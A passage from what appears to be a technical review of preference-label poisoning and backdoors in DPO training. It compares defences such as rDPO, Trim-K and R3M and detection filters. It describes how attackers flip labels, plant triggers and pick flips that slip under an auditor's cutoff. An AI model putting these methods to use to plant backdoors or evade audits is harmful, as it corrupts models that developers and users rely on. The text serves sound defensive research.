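The targeted column comes from one attack on one target. Only the random condition was repeated, so we don't know how much results would vary across other targets. The difference between 0.289 and 1.079 is unlikely to be chance, but a different target could produce a different ranking.

The attacker was also unusually powerful. It knew every pair, the embedding model, the reference policy and the result of training on clean labels. It flipped 30% of the labels, a rate Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. In 35,256 training pairs, the two replies had identical embeddings, so flipping their labels would have changed nothing. The embedding model read at most 256 tokens, and long posts probably left no room for the replies. The attacker flipped about 38% of the remaining labels.

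The attack could not achieve the same goal with fewer flipped labels. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues ran it on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The gap between the required and achieved shifts was 10–17% with 30% of labels flipped and 67–70% with 5% flipped. Plain DPO's divergence, measured here only on the two original replies, was 0.07–0.12 with 30% flipped and 0.010–0.015 with 5% flipped. This test didn't include rDPO or Dr. DPO, so it doesn't show where the reversal begins.

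The formula above gives a partial answer for rDPO, which multiplies the shift an attacker adds by 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 1.01 at an assumed flip rate of 0.5%, 1.25 at 10%, 1.67 at 20% and 2.5 at 30%. Developers choose ε to cover all errors, most of which are honest mistakes. If they assume a rate of 20%, rDPO multiplies the attacker's shift by 1.67 even if the attacker has flipped very few labels, whereas setting ε to match only a small attack would barely strengthen it. Even after it is multiplied, the shift may be small in absolute terms.

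The experiment also had no trigger. The attack changed the policy's preferences on every post, and because all posts shared only 384 weights, the model had little capacity to treat a few of them differently. A backdoor depends on such exceptions, so the figures in the table don't estimate how these methods would perform against one.

### Tests on full language models

Researchers have tested noise-tolerant methods against deliberate label flips in a full language model, though seldom with a trigger. Jian and Yang (*TPO*, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B on preference pairs after flipping a share of the labels, either at random or on the pairs with the largest reward-model margins. The largest-margin flips contradicted the clearest preferences in the data. They then measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

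rDPO did best under random flips, as it had in the log-linear test. When the flips hit the largest margins, Dr. DPO performed strongly at low flip rates, but their own method, TPO, overtook it and the other methods at higher ones. Dr. DPO's early success contrasts with its poor results in the log-linear test. The likely reason is that a few flips among very clear preferences stand out against the correct labels on similar pairs, a contrast that fades as the flip rate rises.

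TPO prepares for three kinds of change between training and use: in the mix of groups, in the wording of prompts and in the preferences themselves. The part that deals with preferences adds a penalty to the DPO loss ℓ(m):

ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0)

The penalty applies only to pairs where the model agrees with the label. For the rest, the loss is the same as plain DPO's. Where the penalty applies, the gradient factor is σ(−m) − ρ, the same as cDPO's with a flip rate of ρ, so training stops widening the margin once it reaches log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 when ρ is 0.05. Jian and Yang suggest that limiting confidence this way helped against the larger attacks. That would fit with the fact that only cDPO, among the earlier methods, weakens a wrong majority, but TPO's other two parts may also have contributed.

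The same paper's results also suggest that robustness reduces accuracy when there is no attack. In a separate test where the training and test data had the same distribution, plain DPO on Llama-3.2-1B ranked 88.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 87.5% for WDPO and 84.2% for Dr. DPO. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, WDPO and Dr. DPO were both about two points behind DPO. Dr. DPO was therefore less accurate than DPO in real language models, although it had matched clean DPO almost exactly in the log-linear model.

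One published test combined a noise-tolerant method, a trigger and a full language model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B by poisoning the HH-RLHF preference data. They added the trigger to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers, so that the model would become less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appeared. A separate reward model scored the results. The table shows how far the poisoned model's score fell below a cleanly trained model's on prompts with the trigger, and how far the two scores differed on prompts without it.

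| Training method | Helpfulness: drop with trigger | Helpfulness: change without trigger | Harmlessness: drop with trigger | Harmlessness: change without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 0.7 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 0.9 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 | 1.9 |

rDPO gave little protection. It left the attack on helpfulness as strong as before and weakened the attack on harmlessness by about three points. It didn't make the backdoor much stronger either, so the dramatic reversal in the log-linear test did not recur here. This agrees with the method's formula: if the trigger appears only in poisoned pairs, plain DPO already learns the attacker's preference, and the correction has little left to reverse.

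When the trigger was absent, the helpfulness of the rDPO model's answers stayed closer to a clean model's than the DPO model's did. The backdoor was as effective as before, but slightly harder to spot in a routine evaluation. IPO, the squared-loss method, resisted the trigger best, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because it overfits less. But its answers without the trigger also changed the most, by 21 points, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the poison altered the model more generally.

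These results come from one model, and small differences between methods could be due to chance. No published test on a full language model appears to have used a triggered backdoor against Dr. DPO, Hölder-DPO, RE-PO or RW-DPO. So for the methods that calculate a reliability weight for each label, no experiment has directly shown whether planted pairs get high or low weights.

### Backdoors made only of wrong labels

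There is more evidence on triggers in image classification, because researchers there have studied noise-robust training for longer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tested five noise-robust training methods against two backdoor attacks. In both attacks, as in label flipping, the attacker changes labels but cannot alter the training images.

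The first attack, FLIP-opt, chooses wrong labels so that training on them imitates training on images that contain a trigger. The second, GCB, starts from a feature that some images already have, usually a tendency towards certain colours. A generator learns to add this feature to any picture, and a second network learns to recognise it. The attacker relabels the training images that show the feature most strongly as a single target class. Once the model is in use, the attacker runs an image through the generator, and the model assigns it to that class.

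The researchers used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. GCB relabelled 1% of the images outside the target class, and FLIP-opt had a poisoning rate of 3%. The table shows the share of triggered test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

| Training method | FLIP-opt, CIFAR-10 | GCB, CIFAR-10 | FLIP-opt, CIFAR-100 | GCB, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
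| Ordinary training | 78.2% | 100% | 64.9% | 96.7% |
| Self-paced learning | 9.4% | 100% | 48.8% | 78.2% |
| Perturbation-robust learning | 82.8% | 100% | 47.9% | 87.6% |
| Bootstrap | 14.3% | 100% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| DivideMix | 24.4% | 100% | 64.5% | 86.7% |
| MentorMix | 35.6% | 100% | 80.3% | 92.7% |

On CIFAR-10, four of the five methods greatly weakened FLIP-opt, but none affected GCB. Self-paced learning, which starts with the examples the model finds easiest, nearly eliminated FLIP-opt but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.5% to 84.5%. Noise-robust training can therefore stop a deliberate attack, but a method that stops one label-only backdoor may not stop another.

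The results for FLIP-opt on CIFAR-100 are more worrying. Bootstrap trains on a blend of each recorded label and the model's own prediction, much as RE-PO blends a label with its opposite. It cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but raised the rate from 65% to 94% on CIFAR-100. MentorMix also weakened the attack on CIFAR-10 and strengthened it on CIFAR-100. The reason is unclear. Bootstrap's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images fell by about seven points, so a developer might have noticed a problem with the model but would have had no reason to suspect a stronger backdoor.

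Xu and colleagues think GCB survives noise-robust methods because those methods are designed to handle random errors, while GCB's wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. All the relabelled images share a visible feature, so a model can learn a simple rule that fits them.

GCB also benefits from a trigger that is stronger in use than in training. The relabelled images show the feature only at its natural strength, and the generator later exaggerates it. During ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the attack worked on almost every triggered test image after four passes through the data, but the model took longer to learn the wrong labels on the training images. A method that discounts labels that still disagree with the model's predictions could therefore discount the mislabelled examples and still leave the backdoor working, because even a weak association between the feature and the wrong label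 is enough once the attacker exaggerates the feature.

The wrong labels were also hard to find afterwards. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a tool that uses a model's predicted probabilities to identify likely label errors. The model's confidence in the relabelled images was at least as high as in many correctly labelled ones, so CleanLab could not separate the two groups.

Unlike a label on a photograph, a preference label ranks two answers instead of naming a fixed category, and no one has a generator that reliably exaggerates a natural feature of a prompt as image generators do for photographs. But an annotator who cannot edit prompts could still use the basic idea by flipping labels only on prompts that already share some feature, such as a topic or tone, and later writing prompts in which that feature is unmistakable.

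## What can defences designed for an adversary guarantee?

rDPO makes an average-case promise, which holds only if labels flip at random at the assumed rate. A worst-case promise covers every possible set of at most K flips, including the most harmful one, so the defender doesn't have to guess how the attacker chose them. It limits how far a model trained on the altered labels can end up from one trained on clean labels.

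In this field, "worst case" often refers to a data distribution or a set of rewards. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides robust methods into those that assume a noise model and those that guard against the worst data distribution near the observed one. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, guard against the lowest rewards consistent with sparse comparisons. None of these approaches starts from a limit on the number of flipped preference labels.

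### Scoring pairs by the damage a flip could do

Yang and colleagues designed two defences that start from such a limit, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. In a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label shifts the gradient by a constant vector, and both defences score the pair by that vector's length, s = β‖v‖. Flipping the label on two nearly identical answers barely changes the gradient, so that pair scores close to zero.

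Trim-K scores all N pairs, drops the K with the highest scores and trains on the rest with ordinary DPO. Because flips don't change the scores, the defender needs only an upper limit K on the number of flips, not a trusted set. An attacker who also writes the answers could evade the filter by keeping the scores of planted pairs just below the cutoff.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the K riskiest ones less weight. The pair at rank r, counting from the highest score, gets the weight

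exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

and every pair below rank K gets a weight of 1. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the riskiest pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair at rank 24,000 had 0.30, and pairs near the cutoff had almost 1. A very small τ turns the method into Trim-K, and a very large one turns it into plain DPO.

### What the bound limits

Trim-K's training gradient can differ from the clean gradient because the method has discarded honest data, and because some flips may have survived. The bound keeps these two harms apart:

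‖trimmed gradient − clean gradient‖ ≤ D + K·h/(N − K)

D is the harm from discarding data, measured as the gap between the average clean gradient of the remaining pairs and that of all pairs. The other term is the harm from flips that survive trimming. In the worst case, all K flips are among the remaining N − K pairs, but none of those pairs scores above h, the highest remaining score.

Dividing this sum by μ, the curvature of the training loss, gives a limit on how far the policy's weights can move, however long training lasts. The divergence between the two policies on any prompt is at most half the square of that limit. The proof requires the weights to stay within a fixed region, because outside it the curvature can fall towards zero and the gap between the policies could grow with every step.

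The defender can't measure D without clean labels, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a bound that depends only on the scores, (K·h + T)/N, where T is the sum of the K highest scores. But an attacker can shift plain DPO's gradient by at most T/N, so the computable bound for Trim-K is never better than the bound for plain DPO, which has no defence.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K = 100, with 100 pairs scoring 1.5 and the next highest scoring 0.5. The bound is 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.025 for Trim-K, but surviving flips account for only 0.005 of the Trim-K bound. Trimming improves the worst case only if the true D is below 0.010, which requires the discarded pairs to have roughly the same effect on training as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

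The guarantee is also very loose. In the main experiment, β was 1, the features had 384 dimensions and K was 30% of the data. If training can move the weights in all 384 directions, μ is at most h²/1,536, so the surviving-flip term alone allows the weights to move by 658/h. Since h can't exceed 2, the limit is at least 329 units. In the two deliberate attacks, the weights of the policies trained with Trim-K actually moved 8 to 32 units.

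### Results against chosen flips

The experiment used the same 160,000 Reddit pairs, attacks and divergence measure as the comparison of noise-tolerant methods. The penalty in the table applies to squared distance from the reference policy. K was set to zero for the clean labels and to the true number of flips elsewhere.

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
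|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K got its best result, 0.018 against 0.155 for DPO, when the attacker flipped the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores and Trim-K removed exactly those pairs. The remaining 0.018 came from losing the data, since Trim-K scored the same when it removed those pairs with their labels intact. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose other pairs.

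The targeted attack did choose other pairs, although the attacker wasn't trying to evade Trim-K. Only 42% of its flips were among the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, which Trim-K removed. Trim-K therefore discarded 20,232 flipped pairs and 27,768 honest ones, lowering the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 25%. The policy still ended up further from the clean one than under plain DPO, at 0.335 against 0.289. The discarded honest pairs also had large gradients and had been counteracting the attack.

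Adding the penalty lowered Trim-K's divergence to 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The penalty accounts for 93% of the combined improvement over plain DPO, and trimming accounts for the rest. When Yang and colleagues removed random pairs instead of high-scoring ones, the divergence was about 0.009 higher in the targeted attack. With clean labels or random flips, removing random pairs worked slightly better.

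### Smaller attacks and a wrong K

The advantage disappears when the attacker has a smaller budget. The next table comes from Yang and colleagues' smaller test on three datasets. Its divergences cover only the two original answers to each prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
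| Stanford Human Preferences, 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| Stanford Human Preferences, 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the data poisoned, Trim-K with the penalty at least doubled the divergence, so the defence did more harm than the attack. Divergence was about the same with and without the defence at 10% poisoning on Stanford Human Preferences, and somewhere between 10% and 20% on the other datasets. Many published backdoor attacks need far less poisoned data than that, and *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

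A defender also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are wrong. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the method discards useful data, although the harm was modest in the main experiment. With clean labels and K set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

In another test, the attacker always flipped 20% of the labels while the defender's K ranged from zero to 32% of the data. Without the penalty, every K above zero made Trim-K worse than plain DPO on all three datasets. With the penalty, a larger K helped slightly. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence fell from 0.039 at K = 0 to 0.036 at K = 32%.

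Yang and colleagues then chose the best K for each method, dataset and random seed by comparing the results with a policy trained on clean data, which a real defender wouldn't have. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least 20%, the minimum for the guarantee to apply, so the K that works best may carry no guarantee.

For neural networks there is no guarantee at any K, because the effect of a flip changes as the model trains. In a test with a network of eight hidden units and 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the Trim-K figure to 0.106. The method may therefore be useful beyond log-linear policies, but this network is tiny compared with a language model, and the penalty again made results worse overall when only 5% of labels were flipped.

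### Why the order of noise and attack matters

Other theoretical work asks how much reward a model loses when an attacker controls a share α of the labels. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the attacker inspect the whole dataset and then set up to that share of labels at will. For linear reward models and log-linear policies, they bound the error in the learned weights by a constant times

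(√α + √(d/n))/γ

where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features and γ is small when preferences are very one-sided. More data shrinks √(d/n) but leaves √α unchanged, so collecting more labels doesn't wash out an attacker who keeps the same share.

They also consider labels flipped at random to protect annotators' privacy. If each label flips with probability ε, the training method has to scale up the remaining signal by a factor of c = 1/(1 − 2ε) to recover the original preferences. If the attacker acts before the random flips, c multiplies only √(d/n). If the attacker acts after them, c also multiplies √α.

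Suppose everyone prefers answer A and 30% of labels flip at random. The recorded share for A is 70%, and the correction subtracts 30 points and divides by 0.4 to recover 100%. If an attacker changes 10% of the labels to B before the random flips, the recorded share is 66% and the corrected share is 90%, an error of 10 points. If the attacker changes 10% after the flips, the recorded share is 60% and the corrected share is 75%. The error grows to 25 points because dividing by 0.4 enlarges the attacker's change along with the signal.

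Honest mistakes have the same mathematical form as privacy noise. They don't alter a hostile annotator's labels, so an ordinary preference dataset resembles the harder case, where the attack comes after the noise. For log-linear policies, Zhou and colleagues' method is the same as rDPO, and c is the factor by which rDPO magnifies an attacker's shift. Without privacy noise, c equals 1 and the method is plain DPO, so the √α bound also applies to a model trained without a defence.

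*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) reduces the corruption term from √α to α, which makes it 14 times smaller for a 0.5% attack, and extends the theory to more general policies. But it assumes a weaker attacker. Every label has the same chance α of coming from a bad source, which rules out an attacker who flips all the labels on a few chosen prompts. This accounts for the difference between the two rates, because errors concentrated on a few pairs produce a much larger average squared error than the same number spread evenly.

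*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows the attacker to alter the answers' features as well as the labels, which comes closer to planting whole pairs. Its method repeatedly drops the fraction α of pairs to which the current model assigns the lowest probability, then refits the model to the rest. Unlike Trim-K, this method relies on the model's predictions, so a hostile majority on one kind of prompt could cause it to drop the wrong pairs. The bound on lost reward grows roughly with α, √α or α^(1/4), depending on how well the data covers the possible answers. For a 0.5% attack, these terms are 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number of features.

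### Wrong labels as rare outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare exceptions that may be deliberate. Their method, R3M, gives each pair its own offset b, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes σ(m + b), where m is the reward margin. It adds a penalty λ|b| to the loss, which keeps most offsets at zero. For a given model, the best offset is

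b = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

This offset caps each label's gradient factor, which measures how strongly the label pushes the model, at λ. If λ is 0.3, labels at margins of +2, 0 and −2 have gradient factors of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.30, compared with 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88 under DPO. The cap limits the influence of scattered errors, but also that of honest labels that oppose a hostile majority. In a group of similar pairs with 80% of the labels flipped, R3M would converge to a probability of 0.93 for the worse answer, compared with 0.80 for DPO.

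Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most a constant times (K + M)/n, where K is the number of wrong labels, M is the number of possible combinations of prompt and answer, and n is the size of the dataset. The error vanishes with more data only if K grows more slowly than n. For the proof, they set the penalty so high that raising an offset always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss. The best offset is therefore zero for every pair, and R3M becomes ordinary reward-model training. The theorem limits the damage from a small number of wrong labels, but it doesn't show that R3M reduces the damage or finds those labels.

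In experiments with less severe penalties, R3M outperformed standard training on robot control under three kinds of simulated error. With Llama 2 7B, it also outperformed DPO on dialogue and summarization, including when Bukharin and colleagues flipped labels at random. None of these tests included an attacker with a target.

### Why a rare trigger escapes these bounds

With a trigger, a small attack is no easier to bound than a large one. Suppose the trigger has its own feature in a log-linear model, and only K of the pairs left after trimming contain it. With β = 1, flipping their labels can shift the gradient by up to h·K/(N − K). Only these K pairs contribute curvature along that feature, and it is at most a quarter of h²·K/(N − K). Trim-K's bound divides the shift by the curvature, so K cancels and the limit on how far the weights can move is never below 4/h, or 2 units. The guarantee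 therefore allows a divergence of 2 on triggered prompts even if the attacker flips very few labels. Under the targeted attack, rDPO's average divergence was about half that.

The bounds limit the average reward lost across all prompts. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor could work every time it appears without exceeding them.

### Certificates for a single prediction

Certified defences against backdoors guarantee that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), the limits are on how many training examples the attacker changes, how much each example's input and label change, and how large a trigger the attacker adds to the test input.

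The method trains many classifiers, each on a random sample of the data with noise added to the inputs and labels. It also adds noise to the test input and averages the classifiers' predictions. The certificate holds if the winning class's lead is too large for the permitted changes to overturn.

In the simplest version, which uses random samples and no added noise, the guarantee requires each classifier to train on a small sample. Suppose 500 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and each classifier trains on 100 random draws. About 61% of the classifiers then train on no poisoned examples. The attacker can change the votes of at most the other 39%, so a class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 56% and still wins. With more than 138 draws, over half of the classifiers train on poisoned examples, and even a unanimous vote can't be guaranteed. Adding noise can extend the guarantee when the attacker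 can change each example only slightly.

A language model can't learn much from 138 preference pairs, and training thousands of copies would be very expensive. Rose and Oprea's framework also covers only classifiers, and it assumes the attacker can't insert or delete examples. A reward model's choice between two answers is a two-class prediction, so a developer could in principle certify it. But the certificate wouldn't cover the text a language model writes after training on those rewards.

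Developers can avoid the problem for some tasks by not using preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues note that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, can score answers with a fixed rule instead of a reward model, so an attacker has no preference labels to flip. This works for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not for judgements about tone or harm. It also leaves the earlier fine-tuning stage open to poisoning.

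## Which detection methods find poisoned pairs, and which miss them?

Detection methods give each pair a suspicion score, so a developer can delete the most suspicious pairs, check them by hand or trace them to whoever supplied them. If the score comes from a model trained on the suspect labels, an attack that changes the model also changes it.

### The trained model's confidence

After training a model with Hölder-DPO, Fujisawa and colleagues use it to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a recorded label. Their estimate of the share of wrong labels simplifies to

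1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ))

The means are taken over all pairs, and γ has the same value as in the loss. The method then flags the estimated share of pairs, starting with the lowest p. If the model gave every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the formula would return the exact share of flipped labels.

In the film-review test with random flips, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the estimate was only 24%. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that are flipped, was 93%, but the method flagged so few pairs that it found only about 55% of the flips. Raising γ from 2 to 6 increased the estimate to 41% and the share of flips found to about 86%, but reduced precision to 83%.

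Detection was nearly perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. The shared style of those answers probably made flipped pairs easier to recognise.

The estimated error rate for the original HH-RLHF labels was about 25%. This is probably too high, because the formula treats any variation in the model's confidence as a sign of wrong labels. If every label were correct but p were 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.6 for the rest, the formula would still return 7%. Deleting the flagged pairs still helped. Plain DPO trained on the remaining pairs did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. In many of the deleted pairs, both answers complied with a request that the model should have refused, so neither was clearly better.

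A backdoor that the model has learned lowers the estimate when it should raise it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are honest mistakes, and p is 0.05 for the mistakes and 0.95 for the other labels. The estimate is then 18.9%. Adding 500 planted pairs that the model has learned to fit, also with a p of 0.95, lowers it to 18.0%, so the dataset looks slightly cleaner after the attack.

RW-DPO flags every pair whose reliability weight falls below 1. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, it found 70% of the flips with 83% precision when the flips were least clear-cut, and 98% with 94% precision when they were most clear-cut.

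In a real language model, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of randomly flipped pairs and 12% of clean pairs. At those rates, its flags would be of little use against a small attack. If 500 of 100,000 labels were flipped and the rest were correct, it would flag 150 flipped pairs and about 11,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in 80 would be right. Even that would require planted flips to be as easy to spot as random ones.

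### Anomaly filters that missed DPO backdoors

Image-classifier researchers have developed filters that search a poisoned model for other traces of an attack. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the conference version of their earlier study, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried several of these filters on backdoors planted in HH-RLHF's safety data, with 5% of the pairs poisoned.

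The spectral filter finds the direction in which the model's last-layer representations of the examples vary most. In image classifiers, poisoned examples tend to lie far along that direction, so discarding the most extreme examples removes much of the poison. In the language models, the filter did not separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, even though the backdoor worked.

Another filter groups examples by their last-layer gradients and drops isolated groups. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried sorting the examples into 5 and 10 groups at three points in training. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned pairs contained one to five pairs each, too few for removing them to matter.

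Deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest training loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, however the attacker had chosen them. Deleting the 10% with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned pairs when the attacker had chosen them by margin, but missed most of those chosen at random or by gradient.

One would expect low losses once the model has learned the trigger. The model can easily tell apart the answers in pairs chosen by margin, which may be why those pairs' losses fell furthest.

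Even the successful filter would have left a dangerous share of poisoned pairs. Removing 10% of the data, including 60% of the planted pairs, lowers the poisoned share from 5% to 2.2%, and the same attack worked on Mistral with only 1% poisoned. Without an attack, the filter would delete the pairs the model had learned best.

All these backdoors used a fixed trigger at the end of the prompt, so a search for repeated prompt endings might have found pairs that the more elaborate filters missed.

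### Features that don't depend on the suspect labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures how much a detector loses by using a poisoned model. The study changes only the features the detection test uses, working with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

The attack was FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, in this case 1,500 of them (3%). It chooses the wrong labels in the same way as FLIP-opt. The trigger was a faint wave pattern, which the attacker added only to test images. The poisoned classifier labelled 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer in one version of the attack, and 94.7% of dog images with the trigger as cats in another.

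The detection test finds the 20 images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. The given image's suspicion score is the share of these neighbours with a different label. Dey and Islam measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

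| Source of the features | AUROC in the dog–cat attack |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of classifier, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The clean-label classifier is a control, since a developer with clean labels would have nothing to audit. Its high score shows that a classifier's features normally work well for this test. They fail when the classifier is trained on the poisoned labels, because training moves the features of the mislabelled dogs closer to those of the cats, until the dogs' labels match their neighbours' labels.

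The poisoned classifier's loss on each image was better at distinguishing flips from clean images, with an AUROC of 0.757. But a filter that used it to catch 90% of the flips would also have deleted 29,393 clean images.

A different test worked best on the DINOv2 features. It compares each image with the average features of every class, after excluding the fifth of each class furthest from the average. Catching 90% of the flips this way would also remove 2,082 clean images in the dog–cat attack and 69 in the truck–deer attack.

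Dey and Islam then deleted the images flagged by this class-average test and retrained the classifier. Deleting 2,981 images reduced the truck–deer attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 89.5% to 92.2%. In the dog–cat attack, deleting 2,728 images reduced the success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%. A classifier trained on clean labels makes the same mistake on only 6.1% of triggered dogs, so part of the backdoor remained.

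SPECTRE, a strong published defence that uses the poisoned model's features, deleted 10,000 images in each case. The attack's success rate was then 1.0% for truck–deer and 51.3% for dog–cat.

Activation clustering worked much worse with DINOv2's features than with the poisoned classifier's. The method looks for a separate subgroup within a class and doesn't compare an image's label with those of similar images. Within the cat class, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned classifier's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned classifier represented the flipped images as a distinct group because it had learned the backdoor, which DINOv2's features wouldn't be expected to reflect.

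### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

A higher AUROC did not always lead to a safer model. Dey and Islam compared the class-average test with Confident Learning, the method behind the CleanLab tool, on the same DINOv2 features. Each method deleted 2,728 images in the dog–cat attack. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, but after retraining the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the class-average test. In one of the other three attacks, the method with the higher AUROC also produced the less safe model.

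This can happen because AUROC scores the whole ranking, while a developer deletes only the examples at the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to flips near the top, was 0.353 for Confident Learning and 0.727 for the class-average test.

The problem would be worse for a small attack on preference data. A detector that caught 95% of 500 planted pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of 99,500 clean ones would have an AUROC of about 0.95. It would flag 475 planted pairs and 4,975 clean ones.

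Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who had the auditor's features and scoring code and chose only flips that scored below the auditor's cutoff. The class-average test, which had done best against the ordinary attack, found 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour test found 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour test was also harder to evade directly, because only 5 flips scored below its cutoff, compared with 579 for the class-average test.

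Switching tests, however, reduced the attack's success only slightly, even though it caught many more flips. When the attacker targeted the class-average test and the auditor used that test to delete 5% of the data, the auditor caught 28% of the flips and the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time. With the neighbour test, the auditor caught 45% of the flips, and the attack still succeeded 22.2% of the time.

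Even without any deletions, the attacks designed to evade an audit succeeded less than about 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted dog–cat attack. An audit that a capable attacker can evade may therefore still force the attacker to use weaker poison.

The audit's success depended partly on how similar the two classes were. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the wrong label and still match at least half of their neighbours. The count was zero for trucks in the truck–deer attack, where the audit removed the backdoor. It was 265 for dogs in the dog–cat attack, where about a quarter of the attack survived, as it did in two others with counts of 72 and 82. Only one attack with a count of zero was tested, so the count is promising as a warning sign but not yet reliable.

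### Would this work on preference pairs?

A developer could apply the neighbour test to preference pairs by embedding both answers with a language model that hadn't trained on the dataset, then subtracting one embedding from the other. The test would compare each pair's label with the labels of other pairs whose answers differ in a similar way.

This test would work only if similar differences between answers usually led to the same preference. Using DINOv2's representations, 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images can be classified correctly from their neighbours. Preferences are less regular, because the same difference can make an answer better for one prompt and worse for another. The test seems more likely to catch a label that ranks bomb-making instructions above a refusal than one that ranks a slightly less helpful explanation above a better one.

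To stand out, planted pairs would also need honestly labelled neighbours. FLIP adds no trigger to the training images, so a mislabelled dog image still has correctly labelled dog images as neighbours. A preference attacker often puts a trigger in the prompt. If the features reflect that trigger, the planted pairs become one another's neighbours and their labels agree. Embedding only the answers would exclude the trigger, but also the prompt context needed to judge them. It would not help against an attack on a topic such as Coca Cola, which appears in the answers.

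Ordinary errors would still make an attack hard to find. If 15% of labels were honest mistakes and 0.5% were planted, even a perfect detector of wrong labels would flag 30 honest mistakes for every planted label.

The developer would also have to make sure that the embedding model was independent of the labels, because the web text used to train such models may include public preference datasets and their labels. Dey and Islam raise a related concern about DINOv2, which was trained on web images similar to those in CIFAR-10 and might do worse on medical scans or satellite pictures.

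### Working back from a trusted set

A trusted set provides evidence that an attacker hasn't altered. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use one to find training pairs that make a reward model worse. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on the trusted set would change if a training pair received slightly more weight:

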